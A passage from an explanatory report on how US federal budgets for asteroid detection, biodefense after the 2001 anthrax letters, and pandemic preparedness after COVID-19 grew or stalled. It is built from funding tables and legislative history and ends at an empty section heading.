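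Because planetary defense had a separate budget line, NASA could fund a telescope that had not won a science competition. It reorganized the project as NEO Surveyor in 2020. But NASA did not give the project the funding it requested in fiscal 2021, and in fiscal 2023 the project got $90 million, although NASA had projected that it would need $174.2 million. The inspector general blames these shortfalls for raising the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delaying the launch from 2026 to 2028. The fiscal 2023 shortfall came while the program was getting the best publicity in its history, as the fiscal year began within days of DART's successful impact.

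### How much of the growth will last?

By fiscal 2024 NASA had $296.7 million for planetary defense, more than twice Dreier's figure for the year before. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) breaks down the total and gives the administration's plans up to 2030, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | NEO Surveyor | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (received) | 255.7 | 41.0 | 296.7 |
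| 2026 (requested) | 266.3 | 38.0 | 304.2 |
| 2027 (planned) | 305.5 | 40.8 | 346.3 |
| 2028 (planned) | 37.1 | 44.0 | 81.0 |
| 2029 (planned) | 33.1 | 51.0 | 84.1 |
| 2030 (planned) | 33.0 | 41.0 | 74.0 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because NASA rounded the figures.)

Almost all of the growth since 2014 has gone into spacecraft. The program that pays for ground-based telescopes, orbit calculations and impact studies had $41 million in fiscal 2025, compared with $40 million in 2014. US prices rose by more than a third in those years, so the program could buy about a quarter less. The base budget grew mainly between 2010 and 2014, when it rose from $4 million to $40 million, and NASA had requested half of that before the meteor.

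The planned total falls by 77% in 2028, when NEO Surveyor should be finished. Such a drop is normal after a launch. NASA avoided one after DART because it had another spacecraft to build, but it has no mission lined up to follow NEO Surveyor. The inspector general found that managers would not promise money without a detailed long-term plan, and the planetary defense office could not write that plan without knowing how much money to expect.

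The office also had only one full-time civil servant in May 2025, helped by a contractor and some part-time staff, although it was responsible for a $1.6 billion telescope project and for warning the government of an impact. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so public opinion is not the obstacle. The NASA Office of Inspector General nevertheless judged that NASA had not made planetary defense a priority over the previous decade, most of which came after Chelyabinsk.

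### The 2025 scare and the latest budgets

The asteroid 2024 YR4 offered another test. A NASA-funded telescope found it in late December 2024. Astronomers thought it was between 40 and 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city, and calculated that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. In January 2025 the estimated chance passed 1%, the level at which NASA must alert the rest of the government and the United Nations. It peaked at about 3% in February, then fell to almost zero after more observations.

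Three months later the administration published its request for fiscal 2026, which would have cut NASA's planetary science budget by about a third from its 2024 level. Planetary defense got a small increase, from $296.7 million to $304.2 million, but the details don't support crediting the asteroid for it. NEO Surveyor was in the most expensive stage of construction and accounted for the whole increase. The request for the rest of planetary defense, including the searches that had found 2024 YR4, fell by $3 million. The administration also wanted to cancel OSIRIS-APEX, a mission that would send an existing spacecraft to study the asteroid Apophis after it passes close to Earth in April 2029.

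Politicians used the 2024 YR4 scare to defend NASA's budget. In an opening statement for a hearing on planetary defense that spring, the House Science Committee Democrats described the asteroid as a taste of the threat, then turned to the proposed cuts at NASA. They argued that the existing system had worked and deserved protection, which is easier than arguing for something new.

Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, about $34 million more than the administration had requested, and gave OSIRIS-APEX $20 million. Dani DellaGiustina, the scientist who leads OSIRIS-APEX, has said that the mission's value for planetary defense helped save it. The asteroid hazard may have made a difference in that case, but Congress also rescued many missions unrelated to asteroids, after a large campaign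 by scientists and space enthusiasts.

The administration tried again in April 2026, requesting a 46% cut to NASA's science budget for fiscal 2027 but including money for NEO Surveyor. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) points out that the telescope is one of three large science missions the administration spared, all close to launch. The other two, a spacecraft for Saturn's moon Titan and an astrophysics telescope, have no role in planetary defense. NEO Surveyor's survival is therefore poor evidence that the administration was thinking about impacts. It is also hard to say how planetary defense as a whole would fare because, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), NASA had not published the figures needed to compare individual programs with the year before.

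In May the House Appropriations Committee proposed at least $283.7 million for the telescope, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. That is less than Congress provided for 2026 and about $22 million less than NASA had planned a year earlier for 2027. Senate appropriators released a bill in November with $24.9 billion for NASA overall and a small increase for science. Neither proposal has become law. The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub* reports that NASA began the fiscal year on temporary funding at the 2026 level, which runs out on December 11, 2026, and that senior appropriators expect to need another extension.

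NASA (2026) reported that in October 2026 engineers were still preparing the sunshade for the NEO Surveyor telescope, which is due to launch by June 2028. In April 2029, the asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth, close enough to see without a telescope. Under the administration's 2025 projections, NASA's planetary defense budget will by then be about a quarter of the amount planned for 2027.

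## How did the 2001 anthrax letters change US biodefense spending?

US spending on biodefense, meaning preparation against deliberate attacks with disease agents, rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and most of the increase lasted. The biodefense budget of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs most of the government's civilian biodefense work, grew from $294 million in fiscal 2001 to about $4 billion in fiscal 2003. HHS's spending had begun to grow before the letters, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 would probably have raised it considerably anyway. But the amounts being discussed in Washington roughly doubled in the weeks after the first anthrax cases, so the letters probably account for more than half of the first year's increase.

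### The letters

A week after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to several news organizations. In October the same person sent more to two senators, Patrick Leahy and the majority leader, Tom Daschle. Spores also leaked from the envelopes in post offices. Five people died and at least 13 others fell ill, and mail to Capitol Hill stopped for six weeks, CBS News reported. The House side of the Capitol and three Senate office buildings closed, according to Fox News' *Congress Takes Up Bioterror Protections*.

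The letters closely fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. They were sudden and rare, and they harmed people with an obvious shared stake, such as postal workers and congressional staff. Unlike the comet and the Chelyabinsk meteor, they also threatened the legislators who would decide on funding.

An earlier attack had made many more people ill but attracted much less attention. In 1984, members of a religious cult put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in a small Oregon town to keep people from voting in a local election. The attack gave 751 people food poisoning but killed nobody. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Responding to Biological Attacks*, the authorities took it for a natural outbreak and discovered the truth only a year later, when the emergency was over.

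### Growth before 2001

The US government started to take biological terrorism more seriously in the mid-1990s. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least a dozen people. The cult had also released anthrax spores and botulinum toxin in Tokyo several times, without any known casualties. A month after the sarin attack, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City.

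*Bioterrorism* (2001), a survey by the Government Accountability Office, attributes the government's growing involvement to attacks and hoaxes inside the United States. After the Oklahoma City bombing, President Clinton issued a directive on how the government would respond to terrorists with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Congress then authorized $97 million for fiscal 1997 to help cities and states prepare, partly by training emergency workers and setting up medical strike teams.

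HHS got little of this at first. According to White House figures compiled by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), the department had $15.9 million for defense against such weapons in fiscal 1998, $173.1 million in 1999 and $277.6 million in 2000. In 1999 it began to build a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines and to pay states to watch for unusual outbreaks. The large increase came more than three years after the Tokyo attack. The attack may have helped persuade officials that the danger was real, but the delay and the other events of those years make it hard to attribute the increase to the attack.

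Growth had slowed by 2001, when HHS had just under $300 million for biodefense. The administration's regular request for fiscal 2002 was $345 million, which is the best available guide to what HHS would have received without September 11 or the letters. HHS instead received $2.9 billion, so the planned growth accounts for only about 2% of the increase.

The earlier programs also gave Congress something to expand, so in Kingdon's terms, the proposals were ready before the window opened. The stockpile already had eight 50-ton packages of emergency medical supplies that the government could send anywhere in the country within 12 hours. State health departments were receiving grants, and a network of laboratories could test for dangerous germs. In 2000, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Bill Frist, a Republican and a physician, had led a public health emergencies law through Congress.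 In July 2001, HHS Secretary Tommy Thompson had appointed a physician to lead the department's bioterrorism work.

### September 11 or the letters?

On October 3, 2001, the day before health officials announced the first anthrax case, a Senate appropriations subcommittee held a hearing on bioterrorism. Health and Human Services Secretary Tommy Thompson said the administration would ask for $800 million, and Congress was considering two bills that would provide about $1.4 billion, according to Holman's PBS report, *Biological Terrorism Ready or Not*. Robert Byrd, who chaired the full committee, asked "How much money do you need?" after Thompson told him that 13 states had no specialist to track outbreaks and that Byrd's state, West Virginia, was probably one of them.

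Some of that money was already available. At the hearing, subcommittee chairman Tom Harkin said that Congress had approved $20 billion two weeks earlier to fight terrorism, and that he hoped to use part of it against biological weapons (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Bioterrorism, 2001*, 2002). September 11 had therefore made a large increase likely before anyone in Washington knew about the letters.

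Two weeks after the hearing, with one person dead and several infected, the administration asked for $1.5 billion in emergency money on top of the regular $345 million. The request, described in HHS's *Additional $1.5 Billion Proposed to Combat Bioterrorism* (2001), included enough antibiotics to protect 12 million people who might breathe in anthrax. CBS News' *Preparing a Nation for Bioterrorism* contrasted the "new sense of urgency" behind the request with Thompson's earlier assurance that the country was prepared.

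Some members of Congress thought this was too little. Kennedy wanted $8–10 billion and Frist $2–3 billion, according to California Healthline's *Senate Bioterrorism Bill Stalled in Negotiations*, and Frist's spokesperson argued that the public health system could not use as much money as Kennedy wanted at once. In November they agreed on a bill for $3.2 billion. Kennedy told the Senate that the anthrax attack had "sounded the alarm", Coghill reported in the trade publication BioWorld.

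| Date | Proposal or decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 11, 2001 | Regular HHS request for fiscal 2002 | $345 million |
| October 3 | Request the administration was planning | $800 million |
| October 3 | Two bills before Congress | About $1.4 billion |
| October 17 | Regular request plus emergency request | $1.9 billion |
| November 15 | Kennedy and Frist's bill | $3.2 billion |
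| January 10, 2002 | Appropriations for HHS become law | $2.9 billion |

Suppose that without the letters Congress would have settled on one of the sums under discussion on October 3. HHS would then have received between $800 million and $1.4 billion, and the letters would account for roughly 58% to 81% of the increase from 2001 to 2002. This probably overstates the letters' effect, because the hearing took place only three weeks after September 11 and Byrd was practically inviting Thompson to ask for more. The letters might have had a smaller effect in a year when Congress had not just set aside $20 billion to fight terrorism.

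The purposes of the money also help show how much of it was due to the letters. The Postal Service received about $1.3 billion between 2001 and 2005, and surely would not have received it without them. Their role is less clear in the $512 million that HHS got for smallpox vaccine in 2002. The attacks did not involve smallpox, and Thompson told the October 3 hearing that HHS had just moved up delivery of 40 million doses from 2005 to 2002. But the administration asked for enough vaccine for every American only after the anthrax cases.

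### Money first, then the law

Congress could add biodefense money quickly because fiscal 2002 had only just begun and the year's spending bills were still unfinished. President Bush signed the appropriations on January 10, 2002, three months after the first anthrax case.

The authorization came later. The Senate passed the $3.2 billion bill on December 20, but KFF Health News' *Senate Passes $3.2B Kennedy-Frist Plan for Bioterrorism Preparedness* reported that there was no time to reconcile it with the House version before the session ended. The final law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, passed in June 2002 and authorized $4.6 billion. It covered drug and vaccine stockpiles, hospitals, food inspections and water system security, and required food companies to register with the government and give notice of imports. By contrast, the 2005 law on asteroid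 searches came without money.

HHS itemized the first year's money in *Bioterror Funding Provides Blueprint to Build a Strong New Public Health Infrastructure* (2002). The largest share, $940 million, was for federal, state and local public health agencies. Another $645 million was to expand the drug stockpile, and $248 million went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Much of this spending was for one-off purchases, but the administration requested a larger sum in its regular budget for 2003. CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had bought the drugs and vaccines, would get 29% less than the year before, while NIH's biodefense money would rise from $274 million to more than $1.7 billion.

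Congress provided most of what the administration wanted. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the James Martin Center for 1998 to 2000 and from a department chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, for later years. The last column comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. It includes military spending but not Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs.

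| Fiscal year | HHS | All departments |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 16 | |
| 1999 | 173 | |
| 2000 | 278 | |
| 2001 | 294 | 1,327 |
| 2002 | 2,922 | 4,970 |
| 2003 | 3,988 | 5,604 |
| 2004 | 3,949 | 6,321 |
| 2005 | 4,110 (requested) | 7,040 |

HHS's biodefense budget was more than 13 times as large in 2004 as in 2001, but the budget for the government as a whole was less than five times as large, because the military already had a sizable program. In an April 2004 fact sheet, HHS (2004) advertised a 17-fold increase by comparing its own biodefense budget in 2001 with the combined 2004 budgets of HHS and the new Department of Homeland Security, including BioShield.

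Spending changed most at NIH, where the biodefense research budget went from $53 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004. HHS called this the largest increase for any initiative in the agency's history. Almost half of the 2003 money was for buildings and physical security. Spending on the research itself doubled in 2004, from $687 million to $1.4 billion, according to HHS's *FY 2005 Budget in Brief*.

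By the spring of 2004 the government had more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, up from 15 million in 2001, and enough antibiotics to treat 20 million people for anthrax exposure. HHS had 1,700 staff working on public health emergencies, up from 212. All 50 states had plans for responding to a biological attack, though this did not prove they could carry them out.

Frist's worry about spending too much at once may have had some basis. CDC's grants to states and cities had increased almost twentyfold, according to GAO's *Information on Jurisdictions' Expenditure and Reported Obligation of Program Funds* (2005). HHS moved some of the 2004 money to other projects, saying the states had not spent what they already had, but the states disputed this.

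### The level ten years later

The longest record is a series of yearly tallies that researchers at a health security center in Baltimore began after the attacks. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted a total of $24.4 billion for civilian biodefense across the government from 2001 to 2005, or $21.0 billion without BioShield. From 2006 to 2013, annual funding without BioShield stayed between $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion.

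HHS alone had $4.1 billion for biodefense in 2006 and $3.9 billion in 2012, so most of the increase after the letters had become part of the base budget. But the growth had stopped by about 2004. The government-wide total was almost the same in 2013 as in 2006, while US prices rose by about 16%, so the programs could buy roughly an eighth less.

### How Project BioShield worked

A company can sell a measles vaccine to doctors all over the world, but a new anthrax vaccine has essentially one customer, the government, which might lose interest before the vaccine is ready. Medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and tests for biological, chemical or nuclear threats, can take many years to develop, while Congress normally provides money one year at a time.

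Project BioShield was meant to solve this problem by setting the money aside in advance. Bush proposed it in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and Congress put $5.6 billion into a special fund for use over ten years. Part of the money became available in 2004 and 2005, for use through 2008, and the remaining $2.2 billion in 2009, for use through 2013. Companies could see that the government already had the money to buy their products.

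Before the government could spend the fund, the Department of Homeland Security had to determine which agents posed a material threat to the country, as *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* explains. HHS could then use the money to develop and buy countermeasures against those agents for the national stockpile. Companies also needed a way to prove that their products worked, since exposing volunteers to inhaled anthrax would be unethical. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration had finalized a rule that allowed animal tests to replace human ones in such cases.

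BioShield is less closely tied to the letters than the first emergency money is. *Anthrax revisited*, a scholarly review, presents the fund as a result of the letters. That is plausible, since anthrax was near the top of the list of threats and HHS wanted its first purchase to be a new anthrax vaccine. But Bush proposed BioShield more than a year after the letters, when the administration was also worried about Iraqi weapons, and he meant it to protect against botulinum toxin, Ebola and plague as well as anthrax.

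The guarantee did not ensure that companies could develop the products. The first major contract, for that anthrax vaccine, went to a small company called VaxGen, and the government canceled it after VaxGen failed to produce the vaccine. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield eventually added 11 products to the stockpile, but people still disagree about whether the program succeeded.

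The BioShield fund was also less protected from yearly politics than it looked. For several years the government took money from it to support the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency that helps companies through the expensive late stages of development. When the fund's ten years ended, Congress authorized another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, an average of $560 million a year. The authorization did not itself provide the money, so BioShield now depended on annual appropriations, and the administration requested $250 million for the first year.

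Sell and Watson's total for 2009 jumps to $8.2 billion, including $2.2 billion for BioShield, a fund that HHS and Homeland Security spent over several years. The 31% drop in the total from 2009 to 2010 can therefore mislead, because most of it reflects when the money became available.

### What counted as biodefense

Most of the money paid for programs that also had purposes other than biodefense. According to Sell and Watson, such programs made up 88% of the $6.7 billion the administration requested for 2014. They included research on how infectious diseases make people ill, and grants that helped hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients from any disaster. The remaining 12%, or $835 million, was for programs concerned only with biological attacks, such as BioWatch, which samples the air in cities for dangerous germs.

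Excluding BioShield, funding for purely biodefense programs fell from $671 million in 2006 to $435 million in 2010. The United States spent much less specifically to prepare for another anthrax attack than the headline total.

The overlap between biodefense and ordinary disease control began before the letters. GAO found in September 2001 that many bioterrorism programs served both purposes, and that agencies often had to estimate how much of their spending was for bioterrorism. The new money did buy things, and a laboratory that can identify anthrax may also be useful in a natural outbreak. But agencies had a reason to describe their work as biodefense when Congress was paying for biodefense, so it is hard to know how much of the growth was new activity.

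Sell and Watson's total is too narrow in some respects because it leaves out general disaster programs that did not mention biodefense, equipment meant only for soldiers, and money specifically for pandemic influenza. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, also excluded influenza from its main count but listed nearly $8 billion for it separately in 2007.

Although the total held steady, the programs that paid for local staff faced large cuts. The 2014 request for CDC's state and local preparedness program was $658 million, 30% less than the program received in 2002 and almost 50% less after inflation. The administration also wanted to cut the hospital program to 46% below its 2006 level. By 2004, these programs had hired or partly paid for at least 3,850 state and local health workers, whose salaries needed funding every year.

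Less than 2% of US biodefense spending between 2001 and 2008 went to preventing attacks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Most of that paid for work in the former Soviet Union, such as securing dangerous germs and finding peaceful research for former weapons scientists. The Center campaigns for arms control, so it had an interest in making prevention look neglected, but even a much broader definition of prevention would leave it with a small share.

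### Did the new laboratories add to the danger?

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who studied anthrax at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters that brought so much money to biodefense. Ivins killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

This strengthened some scientists' long-standing objection that the spending created new risks. NIH and other agencies had used the money to build dozens of laboratories for work on dangerous germs, and thousands of people had learned to handle those germs. In Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, the microbiologist Richard Ebright estimated that the number of people and institutions with access to live, virulent bioweapons agents had grown 20- to 30-fold, to about 15,000 people at 400 institutions. He argued that any of those people could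 carry out an attack like the one in 2001. The epidemiologist Hillel Cohen worried more about accidents. Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress in 2007 that the country was at greater risk of an epidemic than before, because the laboratories had multiplied without proper oversight.

The critics also doubted that anyone had worked out how many laboratories the country needed. By April 2004 NIH had announced that it would build 20 times as much space as it already had at the highest level of containment, where researchers wear sealed suits and breathe piped-in air. John La Montagne, deputy director of NIH's infectious disease institute, admitted he could not say how much more space was needed until someone had done an assessment.

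HHS defended the program, arguing that scientists could develop countermeasures safely only in specialized, secure laboratories and that the new buildings would also help during natural outbreaks. Michael Kurilla, an official at La Montagne's institute, said the country was "much better off" for the spending and pointed to a new anthrax vaccine and a safer smallpox vaccine, both in the last stage of development.

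These replies justify building some new laboratories, but not as many as were built. The products were also slow to arrive. In 2002 the institute's director, Anthony Fauci, set a goal of producing a vaccine and two kinds of drug for each of about two dozen diseases within ten years. Six years later, no company was manufacturing any of these products commercially.

The Ivins case is weaker evidence against the expansion than it first appears. Before the new money arrived, Fort Detrick had already worked on anthrax for decades, and about 100 scientists had access to the strain that Ivins managed. The case showed that a trusted insider could carry out an attack. Whether more laboratories made another attack more likely depends on how carefully they chose and supervised their staff. Ebright had good reason to think that rapid hiring had lowered the average level of experience. C. J. Peters, a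 virologist who knew Ivins, doubted that psychological tests would have identified him as a risk.

The country still had no assessment of how many laboratories and trained workers it needed in 2008, when members of Congress proposed a law that would have required one. By then the government had committed about $1.9 billion to laboratory buildings, roughly four fifths of it before the end of fiscal 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

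## How did COVID-19 change spending on pandemic preparedness?

Congress spent trillions of dollars on the COVID-19 emergency, but it added only about $1 billion a year to four of the main programs that prepare for future pandemics. President Biden proposed much larger sums for preparedness in 2021 and 2022, but Congress approved almost none of that money. Congress did raise the regular budgets of several agencies, and in January 2026 it rejected most of the cuts the Trump administration had requested. The administration has since requested cuts again.

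### Emergency money

Between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress passed six relief laws that together provided about $4.6 trillion. The first provided $8.3 billion, mainly for responding to the disease, including tests and vaccine research. Three weeks later Congress passed the CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion. Most of the $4.6 trillion went to households, businesses, and state and local governments, so the total doesn't measure what the government spent on disease control, let alone on preparing for future outbreaks.

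CDC's share gives a better idea of public health spending. By April 2024, the agency had received $25.2 billion from the relief laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). That is about three times the core budget for its main public health programs in a normal year. CDC also managed more than $40 billion in grants that Congress had funded through HHS, its parent department. By September 2024, state, tribal and local agencies had been awarded $59.6 billion in COVID-19 grants.

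Most of this money paid for the response, such as testing and vaccination, but a small, one-time share went to preparedness. The last relief law, the American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021, included money for public health staff and data systems that had no direct link to COVID-19. CDC used roughly $3.5 billion of it, along with some of its regular budget, to start a five-year grant program for 107 health departments. Response and preparedness spending are therefore hard to separate.

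Congress became reluctant to pay even for the COVID-19 response. In March 2022 the White House wanted another $22.5 billion for vaccines, tests and treatments. Congressional leaders settled on $15.6 billion, then dropped it from a spending bill when members objected to taking part of it from money promised to the states. In 2023 Congress canceled unspent COVID-19 funds as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. CDC lost about $1.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress canceled more public health money in 2024 and 2025.

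### The $65 billion plan

The White House first asked for a large sum for preparedness in March 2021, when it included $30 billion over four years in its jobs and infrastructure plan. The money would have enlarged the national stockpile, sped up vaccine development and built factories in the United States. By July, news outlets were reporting that Democratic negotiators might cut the $30 billion to $5 billion.

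In September 2021 the White House published a more ambitious plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, which called for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Vaccines got the largest share, $24.2 billion. The goal was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat, and enough doses for the whole country within 130 days. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared the effort to the Apollo program. As a first installment, the White House wanted at least $15 billion in Build Back Better, the large social spending bill that Democrats were then negotiating.

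The House passed that bill in November with roughly $10 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, most of it for health departments. The bill needed every Democratic vote in the evenly divided Senate, and Senator Joe Manchin announced in December that he would vote no, for reasons unrelated to pandemics. In August 2022, Democrats passed a smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, without money for pandemic preparedness.

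| Date | Proposal or law | Preparedness money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | White House jobs plan | $30 billion over four years | Congress did not provide it |
| September 2021 | *American Pandemic Preparedness* | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years | Congress did not provide it |
| November 2021 | House version of Build Back Better | About $10 billion, including general public health | Died in the Senate |
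| March 2022 | Biden's budget request for fiscal 2023 | $88.2 billion over five years | Congress did not provide it |
| December 2022 | PREVENT Pandemics Act and yearly spending bill | No large new fund, but higher regular budgets | Became law |

The administration made the largest request, for $88.2 billion, in March 2022, the same month that Congress declined to pay for more COVID-19 vaccines. The administration wanted this as mandatory funding, which would not have depended on yearly appropriations. A year later it reduced its request for HHS to $20 billion, and Congress did not provide that either.

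DeLeo and colleagues predicted during the pandemic that Congress would probably reform public health once the disease receded. The PREVENT Pandemics Act partly fulfilled this prediction by creating a White House office for pandemic policy and requiring the Senate to confirm future CDC directors. But the act mostly authorized programs rather than funding them, and by the summer of 2025 the new office had almost no staff.

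### Regular budgets since 2019

The regular annual spending bills had a more lasting effect. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS, runs four of the most important pandemic programs: BARDA, Project BioShield, the Strategic National Stockpile and the Hospital Preparedness Program. The hospital program is now part of a wider budget line called Health Care Readiness and Recovery.

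The table gives their regular budgets in millions of dollars. The figures from 2025 onward come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, and the earlier ones are the amounts Congress enacted. From 2025 onward, the hospital column covers the whole readiness budget line.

| Fiscal year | BARDA | BioShield | Stockpile | Hospital preparedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 562 | 735 | 610 | 265 | 2,172 |
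| 2021 | 597 | 770 | 705 | 281 | 2,353 |
| 2023 | 950 | 820 | 965 | 305 | 3,040 |
| 2025 | 1,015 | 825 | 980 | 305 | 3,125 |
| 2026 | 1,050 | 850 | 1,000 | 307 | 3,207 |
| 2027 (requested) | 654 | 725 | 938 | 30 | 2,347 |

Total funding for the four programs rose by 48% between 2019 and 2026. Prices rose by nearly 30% over the same period, so the increase after inflation was roughly 15%. BARDA and the stockpile account for all of that gain. BioShield and hospital preparedness each grew by about 16%, which was less than inflation. Funding for the hospital program was still about a third below its 2006 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

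COVID-19 is the most likely reason that funding for BARDA and the stockpile grew. BARDA's budget was already rising before the pandemic, from $415 million in 2014 to $562 million in 2019, or about 6% a year, but between 2021 and 2024 it grew by about 19% a year. BARDA had just helped pay for the COVID-19 vaccines, and the stockpile had run short of masks in the first weeks of the outbreak, so both had strong, recent arguments for more money.

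CDC's core budget also grew unusually fast in 2022 and 2023, by 9.0% and 11.2%. From 2011 to 2021 it had stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion, and in most of those years it changed by no more than 6%. Since 2023 it has been almost flat, at $9.227 billion in 2026. The two increases total about 21%, but prices have risen by at least that much since 2021, so CDC can now buy roughly what it could in 2021. The core budget is only a loose measure of pandemic preparedness, because it also covers cancer, injuries and many other problems besides infectious disease.

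These sums are small compared with the 2021 plan, which would have cost between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year. The four ASPR programs received about $1 billion more in 2026 than in 2019, before adjusting for inflation.

### The cuts Congress refused, and one the House accepted

The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 budget request would have undone much of this growth. It would have cut combined funding for BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza work from $2.15 billion to $1.78 billion, and stockpile funding from $980 million to $750 million. It would also have ended the hospital preparedness grants.

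Congress instead supported more preparedness funding. AONL (2025), an association of nursing leaders, reported that Senate appropriators voted 26 to 3 in July 2025 for a health spending bill with a $4 million increase for hospital readiness. The final law of January 2026 kept half of that increase. Congress gave BARDA, BioShield and influenza about $2.21 billion and the stockpile $1 billion, together roughly $675 million more than the administration wanted. The Senate Appropriations Committee put ASPR's whole budget at $3.7 billion.

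Legislators also tried to make sure CDC spent its money as they intended. They had long listed amounts for individual CDC programs in a statement that accompanied the spending law but was not part of it. In 2026 they made the amounts legally binding for the first time. They told HHS to keep enough staff to do what the law required, and to publish a detailed plan 60 days before moving any CDC program to another part of the department.

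The administration nevertheless asked for similar cuts for fiscal 2027. The largest in dollars would reduce BARDA's budget from $1,050 million to $654 million. About $105 million of that reduction reflects ASPR's plan to move BARDA's salaries and expenses to a new budget line, which leaves a cut of about $291 million, or 28%. Part of the stockpile's smaller decrease also comes from moving salaries. The administration would again end the $240 million in hospital grants, along with the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers that costs $6 million a year.

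ASPR's "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" budget line would rise from $10 million to $327 million. The name is misleading, because most of the increase would fund U.S. production and storage of ingredients for essential medicines. These supplies could help in a pandemic, but they would not replace new vaccines or prepared hospitals.

The administration requested $5.485 billion for CDC, 41% less than the agency's core budget for 2026. Part of that drop reflects a proposal that would move several large programs to other parts of HHS. After adjusting for those moves, the Congressional Research Service calculates a cut of 18%, but warns that this figure excludes cuts to the programs that would move.

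House appropriators rejected some of these proposals in June 2026. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the bill would add $105 million for medical countermeasures and $184 million for CDC programs that prepare for and respond to health threats. It would also fully fund the administration's request for Biothreat Radar, a program to detect new pathogens early.

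The same bill would cut CDC's total funding by $1 billion, to $8.1 billion, mostly from HIV prevention, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. It would also cut $237 million from hospital preparedness, nearly the whole grant program, according to the trade publication R&D World. House Republicans were therefore protecting vaccines, drugs and outbreak detection more than public health in general. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health spending bill on November 16, and Congress has not yet agreed on a final version.

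### The agencies' own estimate of need

US law requires HHS to publish a five-year plan for medical countermeasures by March 15 each year. HHS published one edition in March 2024 and the next in July 2026. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that HHS agencies need $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029. If yearly funding stayed at the level the administration proposed for 2026, the agencies would be $33.5 billion short.

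Almost all of the shortfall is in the last three years, 2027 to 2029. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, a news report on the estimate, compares a need of $53.5 billion for those years with the $20 billion that flat funding would provide. The breakdown below covers all five years in millions of dollars, and BARDA's figures include BioShield and pandemic influenza.

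| Program or agency | Estimated need | If funding stayed at the proposed 2026 level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 37,144 | 9,282 | 27,862 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 8,224 | 3,979 | 4,244 |
| CDC | 3,185 | 2,069 | 1,116 |
| NIH | 17,137 | 16,840 | 297 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 1,198 | 1,198 | 0 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because ASPR rounded the figures.)

This estimate of the gap is slightly too high because Congress gave BARDA and the stockpile more for 2026 than the administration had proposed. Using the enacted amounts for those two programs would reduce the gap by about $2 billion.

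A bigger problem is that the agencies that would receive the money drew up the estimate themselves, "without regard to competing priorities". BARDA alone would need $13.7 billion in 2027, more than six times what Congress gave it for 2026. No agency could expect such an increase in an ordinary year, and BARDA might struggle to spend the money so quickly. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a coherent plan of action and that agencies will have to make tough choices if Congress provides less than the full amount.

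The estimate is more useful as a list of what current budgets leave out. BARDA and BioShield pay to develop a product and buy the first supplies, but the stockpile's own annual budget then has to cover storing and replacing it. Two products have recently moved to the stockpile's budget and up to 11 more should follow by 2029, but ASPR reports that this budget has not kept up. If a product has no other buyers, the manufacturer may stop making it, and the government would lose what it spent on development.

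This would waste some progress. By March 2026, the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared 110 products that BARDA had supported, up from 86 in January 2024.

### The law that expired

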